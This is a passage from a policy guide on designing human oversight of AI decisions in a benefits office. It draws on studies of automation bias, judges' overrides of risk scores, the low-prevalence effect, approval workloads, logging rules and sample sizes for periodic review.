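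In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail hearings where judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations making it less risky for judges to release someone, because they can later point to the recommendation.

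If caseworkers leave errors uncorrected because correcting them is too burdensome, training them to spot errors will achieve little. The office might record an error as missed when the caseworker had noticed it, and send her on another course instead of changing the approval procedure.

### When reviewers improve the final decisions

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that 40 clinicians made while reading knee scans with an AI's help. Bauer describes this as a failure of Article 14(4)(b), the provision on awareness of automation bias, but does not mention that the AI made the clinicians far more accurate overall.

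The clinicians came from 20 hospitals. Each diagnosed 200 scans for a torn knee ligament twice, 14 days apart, once with the AI and once without. They were randomly assigned to start with or without the AI. Their average accuracy was 87.2 per cent without it and 96.4 per cent with it, so errors in 8,000 readings fell from about 1,020 to 290. In 132 of these 290 cases (45.5 per cent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right diagnosis without it.

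The published breakdown of the readings can also be used to separate the cases where the AI was right from the cases where it was wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about ten percentage points, but they still gave the right diagnosis in two thirds of those cases. When it was right, they almost always agreed with it. The AI alone was right in 90.9 per cent of cases, so the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. In the terms of the worked example, the clinicians had a detection rate of 0.67 and a false-rejection rate of about 0.7 per cent.

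The 45.5 per cent figure may overstate automation bias a little, because people sometimes change their minds without being misled. In 0.8 per cent of the readings, clinicians who had been wrong on their own gave the right diagnosis despite wrong advice from the AI. Some of the 132 changes from a right to a wrong diagnosis may also have had little to do with the AI.

Before the test, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its errors and advised them not to rely on it completely. Training designed to meet Article 14(4)(b) would look roughly like this. Wrong advice still misled the clinicians, and none of the 20 the researchers interviewed afterwards believed it had. An office therefore cannot find out by asking its caseworkers whether they have automation bias.

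Accuracy improved most among clinicians without specialist training, rising from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent. The experts' accuracy rose from 96.5 to 98.2 per cent. The AI also cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

### Judges and risk scores

Research on bail decisions is less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether people who have been arrested must deposit money to be released before trial. In a random selection of cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation for or against cash bail. The scores come from a simple formula. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, its designers seem to have estimated weights for nine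 factors with a standard statistical model and rounded them to whole numbers.

To judge whether the scores helped, the researchers had to know which decisions were mistakes. If a judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Let D = 1 if the judge demands bail, and Y = 1 if the person would miss a court date when released without bail. The share of wrong decisions is then

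P(D = 1, Y = 0) + P(D = 0, Y = 1)

The second term can be calculated from the records of people released without bail. The first cannot, but it equals P(Y = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0), where only P(Y = 0) is unknown. Because the cases in which the judge saw the scores were chosen at random, P(Y = 0) is the same with and without them, apart from random variation, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The researchers could therefore measure whether the scores changed the error rate without knowing the error rate.

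The researchers found no significant improvement. The recommendations alone did worse than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely because they called for bail too often. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse, although a 2024 model is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations in the 943 cases where the judge did not see them and the 948 where the judge did.

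| | Judge had not seen the recommendation | Judge had seen the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge departed from the recommendation in a quarter of the cases in the right-hand column, but disagreed with 30 per cent of the recommendations even without knowing what they were. Most of the apparent overrides therefore probably reflect an independent view of the case. A court that recorded only the cases in the right-hand column might mistake these overrides for a sign of careful scrutiny. Similarly, in a benefits office, a log of many overrides would not prove that caseworkers had examined the system's reasoning.

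An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the same instrument, in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to assess and improve the instrument.

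In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to measure how accurate judges are when they override an algorithm in bail cases. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' override decisions were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

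These results are compatible with the Wisconsin trial, because the studies involved different judges and algorithms, and an average over all decisions can hide poor overrides. They suggest that the quality of overrides depends heavily on who makes them. A possible reason, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, is that the more successful judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances, while the less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state. Such an address is weak evidence of how someone will behave before trial. This explanation is tentative because the sample included only 62 judges, but a similar difference could arise in a benefits office. A caseworker who overrides the system because she has seen a missing payslip adds information, while one who overrides it because an applicant seemed evasive on the phone may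 not.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had modest effects on judges at most, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. These findings count against the idea that people inevitably defer to machines. But frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, since a judge can reject many good recommendations and still accept most of the bad ones. Allegheny County's call workers overrode a third of all mandatory labels and still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

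### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main finding as people and AI together doing worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy on decisions but improved results on creative tasks. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, and led to gains otherwise.

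Doing better than the better of the two is a demanding standard. Suppose caseworkers decide 80 per cent of claims correctly, the system 90 per cent, and the two together 87 per cent. Together they do seven percentage points better than the caseworkers alone, but three points worse than the system alone. This result may satisfy an office that buys the system to support its staff, but it is a problem for an office that adds caseworkers as a safeguard, because its applicants would receive more correct decisions from the system alone.

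The knee study shows that this outcome is not inevitable. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician, yet the two together beat it, because the clinicians changed very few of its correct diagnoses. Such a gain is harder to achieve as a system improves. If clinicians correct 67 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly change 0.7 per cent of its correct diagnoses, as in the study, they would correct about 61 errors in 1,000 readings from an AI that is wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, and introduce about 6. At the same rates, with an AI that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, they would correct about 7 errors and introduce about 6 or 7. The review would then hardly improve accuracy, which strengthens the case for requiring approval beforehand for only the riskiest files.

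Another option is to hide the AI's advice where it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues recombined the clinicians' answers from the two rounds of the knee study and estimated that this method would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They did not test it on new readings. A January 2026 simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding weak predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but that showing all predictions was better when the AI was more accurate. An office therefore has to know whether its reviewers or the AI are more accurate on each type of claim before it decides what to hide.

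Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Green adds that policies assuming people can do so create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. Reviewers in both the knee study and the child-welfare study caught a substantial share of errors, so the general claim about people's abilities seems too pessimistic. The warning about false security is better supported, because even the clinicians in the knee study, who did well by the standards of this research, missed a third of the AI's errors.

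### How far the results apply to Article 14

None of these studies tests a complete Article 14 arrangement, with trained overseers, proper authority and enough time. How much an office can learn from them depends largely on the kind of decision it makes. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns questions a person could in principle answer, such as whether a patient is ill. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. This difference may explain much of the contrast between radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions and judges who often ignored the scores they were given.

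The medical studies are probably the better guide for most eligibility decisions, because it is possible to establish facts such as whether an applicant's income is below a legal limit. Predicting with a score which applicants will commit fraud is more like a bail decision, so the office should worry at least as much about caseworkers rejecting good advice for bad reasons.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they would be in most offices. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set of the 2023 study, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in the 2026 pilot. At the benefits office's error rate of 2 per cent, a caseworker who checks 100 files a day sees about two wrong decisions a day. After a week of finding almost nothing, she may look less closely than a radiologist who knows that researchers are studying her. But real consequences could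 make the caseworker more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that call workers may respond differently to a hypothetical report than to a real allegation of child abuse.

There is a larger gap in the evidence on systems that write text. The studies above mostly tested how people respond to scores, categories and marks on images, while a newer benefits system might present a fluent page of reasons for refusing a claim. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning from October 2026, says it is plausible that generative models make automation bias more likely, because confident language can make an output seem more reliable than it is. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Until someone does, an office should not assume that a detection rate measured with scores also applies to written reasons.

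An office can use these studies as a rough planning range until it has measured its own caseworkers. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 20 per cent of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, call workers overrode 43 per cent of the wrong mandatory labels, and clinicians got 67 per cent of the knee scans right when the AI was wrong. If the benefits office's caseworkers fall within this range, requiring their approval before any of the 1,000 daily decisions takes effect would stop between 4 and 13 of the 20 errors.

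## Building an approval gate that stops wrong outputs

A gate on all 1,000 decisions could stop 4 errors a day or 13, depending partly on the individual caseworkers. The office controls much of the rest, including which files they receive, what they see, how long they have and what happens to them when they refuse approval. It should settle the number of files first, because that limits the other choices.

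### Selecting the outputs that need approval

Suppose a careful check takes six minutes, enough to open the documents, compare them with what the system extracted and reach a decision. Checking 1,000 decisions a day would then take 100 reviewer-hours. The office would need 15 caseworkers doing only this for seven hours a day, and it has ten. If it can spare only ten reviewer-hours a day, each of the 1,000 files gets 36 seconds, which is hardly enough to open the attachments. In the same ten hours, reviewers could spend six minutes on each of 100 files.

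The office should use the average time per claim in this calculation, not the time for a typical claim. If four claims in five take 4 minutes and the fifth takes 20, the average is 7.2 minutes, and ten hours is enough for only 83 claims.

Places in the review queue should go first to decisions whose harm is hard to undo, such as ending a housing benefit, and then to the riskiest of the rest. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), suggests adding some randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select for review. Caseworkers then cannot assume that every file in the queue is suspicious.

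Some systems produce more outputs that need checking than any realistic number of staff could handle. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, treats this as a defect of the system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises fixing the underlying problem before putting the system into production.

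### What the caseworker sees, and when

Public authorities often use systems that show their assessment first and then ask an official to confirm or change it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this order matters. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI system. One group saw the advice before giving a judgement and the other saw it afterwards. The advice was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Over two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgements less accurate, especially when they saw it before judging.

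Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice followed it less often, although some still did.

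Having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation therefore has better support than most changes to the screen. The size of the effect in a benefits office is unknown, because the participants in the Spanish experiment were lay people who each saw one wrong recommendation. A caseworker with many files to review may enter a careless first judgement just to reach the next screen.

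This remedy also has drawbacks. The caseworker has to work through the file without help, so the system saves her little time. The office probably has time for this procedure on 100 selected files, but not on 1,000. The caseworker may also keep her first answer when the system is right. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people who had already made a prediction changed it in only a minority of cases after seeing a computer program's estimate.

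The screen should ask for a provisional decision first. It should also be neutral, because a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, as the AP warns. It should not have a button that approves several files at once.

Explanations can improve or worsen people's decisions when they use a system's recommendations. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that suggests well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is difficult and the explanation is simple.

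A plausible reason for the difference is that some explanations make a mistake easier to check, while others only make the output sound reasonable. An explanation such as "Income above the limit" only repeats the grounds for refusal. If it instead reads "Monthly income of 31,200 euros, from the payslip of 3 May", the caseworker can check the payslip and see that the figure is a yearly total.

The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, but doesn't measure how much they improve detection. They may even reduce it when a wrong output gets a high score. If the system misreads a payslip and attaches 98 per cent confidence to the refusal, the caseworker has one more reason to approve it. The scores are probably more useful for selecting files to check than for persuading the person who checks them.

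### Limits on time and workload

ProPublica (2023) and The Capitol Forum investigated an approval step at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared diagnoses with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for them. According to former employees, the software sent mismatches to doctors, who signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records.

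Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, which is as long as the benefits office would need to check a single day's decisions carefully. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

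Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Members later sued the company, according to The Hospitalist. The public account of how the doctors worked rests on leaked documents and anonymous former employees, but given the number of claims, it is hard to see how the doctors could have examined individual files.

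Cigna had set up its process so that doctors did not need to open a file, which means overwork does not explain the case. The company also sent doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. A benefits office could end up with a similar problem if it rewards caseworkers for the number of files they finish. The AP warns that daily minimums and commercial targets can leave reviewers too little time.

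The EDPS recommends in its checklist a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and mandatory breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. At six minutes per file, a caseworker who reviews for five hours a day could have a daily limit of 50 files. Once she reaches it, the remaining files should wait or go to a colleague. A countdown that blocks the "approve" button for 30 seconds is a poor substitute, because she can wait it out without reading the file.

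### Authority to refuse without penalty

Employment advisers in Poland had formal authority to override the algorithm's profile of a job seeker, but they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed a profile at least once, which means many of them knew how to do it.

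An adviser who accepted the result could move on. To change it, she had to write a justification, and the software displayed a reminder in green letters that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that advisers mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds per question.

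The low rate does not prove that advisers let errors through, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. Advisers changed one profile in 170, which could have been right if the algorithm erred that rarely. But such a low error rate is hard to reconcile with an official evaluation, reported by AlgorithmWatch, in which 80 per cent of local job centres wanted the system changed. The government decided to abolish it after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use.

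Advisers also influenced results in ways that the count of overrides did not include. They had to fit people's answers into fixed categories, and the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she chose "too much competition" when someone's main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the profile furthest from the labour market, whatever the score. The benefits office should therefore log changes to the system's inputs as well as to its outputs.

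To learn from overrides, the office needs to know why caseworkers made them. It can ask for reasons without discouraging overrides if approvals require the same effort. For instance, the caseworker could select the document that decided the case, whether she approves the output or overrides it. If this takes 20 seconds per file, it adds about half an hour to a day with 100 files.

The EDPS recommends stating in the task description that the reviewer may override the system. Staff also need to know how to override it. The AP gives the example of a manager who immediately sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions on how to change the alert.

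A rule on blame should cover both wrongly approving an output and wrongly overriding one. If the office investigates only the caseworkers who wrongly overrode the system, approving everything becomes the safest choice for them. The office should judge a decision by what the file showed at the time, and check whether the workload, the screen or the instructions contributed to the mistake before it blames a caseworker.

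### When nobody answers, and where doubts go

If nobody responds to a request for approval, the output should normally not take effect until someone approves it, unless delay would do more harm than a wrong output, as it would with emergency payments. When the system recommends refusing a first claim, the office could pay the applicant an advance, if the law allows it, while the applicant waits for a caseworker to read the file.

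The software should hold each decision until someone has reviewed and approved it. If a manager can release 400 waiting refusals at once, they take effect without review, as they would in a system where decisions stand unless someone vetoes them. The office would probably also breach Article 22 of the GDPR, unless a law authorises automated decisions. Alerts about ageing files should go to someone who can assign more staff, because the caseworker already knows she is behind.

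A caseworker who is unsure needs an option besides approval and rejection. The office might hold the output and let her pass the file to a senior colleague, who must answer by the end of the next working day. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. If necessary, the dispute should go to senior management.

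The person who settles a dispute should not be responsible for how fast the queue moves. One Cigna member appealed against the company's refusal to pay for a 350-dollar blood test. Another of the company's doctors upheld the refusal, and an external reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. A second opinion from the same organisation may therefore not be enough, although a single case cannot show how often internal reviewers are wrong.

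The office also needs a way to escalate problems that affect more than one file. A caseworker who finds the same misread payslip in three claims should be able to reach a supervisor who can halt the system that day. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says people must be able to use it without fear of reprisal.

### Errors that reviewers stop expecting

Even with enough time and authority, people tend to miss things that rarely occur, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

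Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload. About 1 per cent of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

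| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The comparison is imperfect because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. But they probably tried at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

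A reviewer may miss more errors because she has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because she now needs stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these with two measures. With d as the detection rate and f as the false-rejection rate,

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

criterion = −½ · [z(d) + z(f)]

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A higher criterion means that the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

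*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

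The mammography results only partly fit this pattern. For the rates in the table, the formulas give a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic. But their sensitivity was also lower there, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. Interruptions or fatigue could explain the lower sensitivity.

For the benefits office, this effect is another reason to select files for the gate. If the gate covers all decisions, 2 files in 100 contain an error, compared with 10 in the riskiest 100. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when prevalence differed more, so a caseworker who sees errors more often will probably object more readily. The research figures do not transfer directly, because most of the studies involve searching for something in an image, while a caseworker compares documents and applies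 rules.

The effect may also reverse. Some studies find that when people sort items into categories without feedback on whether they were right, they widen a category as its members become rarer. A caseworker who has seen only correct claims for weeks might start objecting to harmless oddities. The office therefore has to track the false-rejection rate as well as the detection rate.

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed in experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that neither forcing people to wait before answering nor showing them half of the display at a time removes the effect. Filming people at work improved their detection in general but did not reduce the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven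 approaches, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also caused more false alarms.

In their own experiments, Becker and colleagues mixed known targets in with the real ones and told participants whether they had found each known target. Participants then found more of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones. Seeded test cases might improve detection as well as measure it, provided they contain the kinds of error the system makes.

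Breaks may help too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This supports limiting how long reviewers work without a break, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

### How a failing gate looks in the records

An office can usually find signs that an approval gate is failing if it records each caseworker's provisional and final decisions and when she opens each document. Each sign can also have a harmless explanation, so it is a reason to reread some of the files before drawing conclusions.

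| Failure | Trace in the records | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too many files | The backlog grows, then approvals come in bursts | Staff saved simple renewals for the end of the day |
| Too few seconds per file | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the documents, or nobody opens them | One page settles the claim |
| Habit | Review times shrink for months and the same reason recurs | Caseworkers have become more skilled |
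| Rare errors that reviewers stop expecting | Caseworkers reject far fewer files than the known error rate would suggest | The provider has improved the system |
| Fear of blame | Caseworkers often abandon a provisional objection, or only a few people ever override | The system's reasons were convincing |

Habit is especially hard to notice because it can grow as the system improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked letters that a simulated model had marked in images. The more accurate the model was, the more often they accepted its marks on the wrong letters. Their overall accuracy still rose, because the model made fewer mistakes. A benefits office could likewise see its total errors fall while its approval gate stops a smaller share of the system's mistakes.

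Recording provisional decisions helps to reveal when caseworkers approve an output for fear of blame. If a caseworker first decides to grant a claim and then approves the system's refusal, either she noticed something because of the system's output or she went along with it despite disagreeing. Rereading 20 such files would probably show which is more common. The Polish records didn't include anything like a provisional decision, so they couldn't be used to work out how often advisers had disagreed without saying so.

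### Training, warnings and rotation

*Check the box!* cites earlier research which found that training that includes the system's mistakes reduces automation bias, apparently because people then check its output more often. An office can provide such training cheaply with old files that the system got wrong. It has to replace the files when the provider updates the system, because the new version may make different mistakes.

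Warnings take even less effort to add, but they are less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports experiments in which warnings reduced how much participants adopted an AI's bias, but the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated. The HR and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment also received a warning, yet they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

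The EDPS recommends rotating reviewers between tasks so that they do not fall into a routine, but it cites no test of whether this raises the detection rate. Rotation also makes less use of reviewers' expertise, since a caseworker who moves from housing benefit to disability claims has to learn new rules. It might be safer to let her decide some claims in her own field without the system. The EDPS and the AP both suggest this kind of exercise. It would maintain her ability to judge claims independently, and the office could compare her decisions with the system's.

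### What a second reader adds

If two caseworkers read the same file and either can block the output, an error gets through only when both miss it. Suppose each has a detection rate of d = 0.6. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with a probability of 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16, and together they detect 84 per cent. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reader adds nothing and the rate stays at 60 per cent. In general, the joint detection rate is

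1 − (1 − d)² − ρ · d · (1 − d)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent readers to 1 for complete overlap. At ρ = 0.5, the two detect 72 per cent, which is only half of the possible gain.

Two readers who share a bias are more likely to miss the same errors. If neither thinks to check whether a family has a disabled child, the second reader will not notice that the payment is too low either. Shared errors also become more likely if both readers see the system's proposal first. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows the other's view. An office that wants independent judgements should choose parallel review, and preferably pair people with different training.

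Becker and colleagues report that experiments on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect have produced mixed results. In one that found no benefit, two people searched together, so their misses were unlikely to be independent. The mammography study gives some reason to expect a benefit. Each of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. Many of the misses were therefore probably lapses that a colleague could have caught, although a colleague in the clinic would have been just as used to finding nothing.

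A second reader doubles the working time and nearly doubles the false rejections. The table assumes that each reader detects 60 per cent of errors, wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct outputs and works independently of the other.

| Second reader for | Extra hours a day | Extra errors stopped | Extra false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 decisions | 100 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| The riskiest 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

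If the second reader reviewed all 1,000 decisions, she would make more wrong rejections than she would prevent errors. The EDPS recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. In a benefits office, that could mean almost every decision, so it makes more sense to use second readers mainly for cases such as ending a housing benefit.

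A third person can settle disagreements, which would arise in about seven of the 100 riskiest files each day. But if she judges no better than the other two and decides alone, the joint detection rate falls from 84 to about 65 per cent, because she dismisses many valid objections. She should see what the objecting caseworker found, such as the line on the payslip that the system misread. If this helps her recognise nine out of ten real errors, the rate rises back to about 79 per cent. Where a wrong decision could make someone lose their home, the office can keep the 84 per cent rate by letting either caseworker's objection stop the output until the caseworkers have resolved it with the applicant.

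## Building a periodic review that finds and repairs harm

Two independent readers who each detect 60 per cent of errors still miss 16 per cent between them, and nobody reads most of the files that do not need prior approval. The office can find the remaining errors only by reviewing decisions that have already taken effect. To repair the harm, it also has to find everyone else affected by the same fault, which requires records it was keeping before anyone suspected the fault.

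### Which records to keep, and for how long

Article 12 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include details such as the input that led to a match and who verified it.

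The European Committee for Standardization's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Such logs might confirm that the benefits office was using the right version without explaining why the system refused a particular applicant.

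The office should therefore agree with its supplier on a fuller record of each decision, including the system version, the source documents, the values the system extracted from them, the output and its reasons, any change a caseworker made, and the date the decision took effect. The extracted values matter because a reviewer can't tell from a payslip alone that the system read a yearly income as a monthly one. CEN also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so the log could record that a payment due on the 30th never went out.

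The office can test its records by giving ten old decisions to a caseworker who did not handle them. If she cannot work out why the system decided as it did, the records lack the detail a review needs. With such records, the office would also struggle to meet Article 86, which entitles people adversely affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

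Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is often too short. In 2016 and 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings that went back to October 2013, which it could not have done properly if it had deleted its records after six months. Where harm is irreversible, CEN would require keeping logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

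A sensible retention period for the office's logs would cover the deadline for appeals, the time within which applicants can claim arrears, and at least one full review cycle. The GDPR does not allow the office to keep personal data longer than necessary, so it should record why it chose that period. If the supplier hosts the logs, the contract should guarantee the office access to them.

### Choosing the interval

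In the earlier example, a faulty update caused 80 extra wrong decisions every working day. If the office reviews decisions weekly, up to 400 of these can accumulate between reviews. The maximum rises to 1,600 with a review every four weeks and 5,200 with one every thirteen weeks.

The office can work out the longest acceptable interval by starting from the harm:

longest interval = days until the harm becomes hard to undo − days needed to check the sample − days needed to trace and pay those affected

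Suppose an applicant can manage for 30 days without housing benefit before the landlord takes action. If checking takes 5 days and tracing and payment take 10, the office has to start a review at least every 15 days. For a small school grant, where a delay of 90 days does little damage, a review every 75 days is enough. An applicant for an emergency payment can't wait the 15 days that checking, tracing and payment take, so periodic review cannot repair a wrong refusal in time and a person has to look at the case earlier.

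Events such as a software update, a change in benefit law or a sudden rise in complaints call for an unscheduled review. The EDPS also recommends reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

### How many files to draw

Let p be the share of files in the pool that contain an error, and d the detection rate. A randomly drawn file leads to the discovery of an error with a probability of p · d, and to no discovery with a probability of 1 − p · d. If the draws are independent, the chance of discovering nothing in n files is (1 − p · d)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

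1 − (1 − p · d)ⁿ

To make this chance 95 per cent, the office needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p · d)

files, rounded up. With p = 1 per cent and d = 0.8, that is 373 files. For small error rates, dividing 3 by p · d gives nearly the same answer.

| Share of files with an error | Files needed at a detection rate of 0.8 | Files needed at a detection rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 748 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 373 | 748 |
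| 2% | 186 | 373 |
| 20% | 18 | 36 |

The last row shows the value of a targeted sample. Suppose the 1 per cent of decisions that are wrong all fall on a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants, so that the system decides 20 per cent of the group's cases wrongly. If the office draws files from that group alone, it needs 18 files instead of 373. At six minutes per file, the review takes less than two hours instead of 37.

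Targeting works only if the office suspects the right group. Useful leads include weaknesses the provider describes in its instructions, clusters of complaints, and types of claim where caseworkers often override the system. The office also needs a random sample to find faults nobody has foreseen. It should record the two sets of results separately, because targeted files contain more errors than usual and would make the system's overall error rate look too high.

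The EDPS recommends a defined sampling rate and gives 10 per cent of the logs as an example. But the chance of finding an error depends mainly on how many files are checked, so a fixed percentage can give a small office too few files and a large agency far more than it needs. Suppose 0.8 per cent of decisions are wrong. A small office that makes 50 decisions a week would check 5 files and have a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A national agency that makes 100,000 decisions a week would have to check 10,000 files, although 373 would give it a 95 per cent chance.

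In the benefits office, 10 per cent can be too much and too little in the same week. Its 500 files are more than enough to find an error that affects 1 per cent of all applicants. But with only about five carers among them, reviewers have just a 58 per cent chance of noticing even one error if the system gets a fifth of carers' claims wrong. They would need about 18 carers' files, more than a third of the week's 50. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the formula assumes a large pool.)

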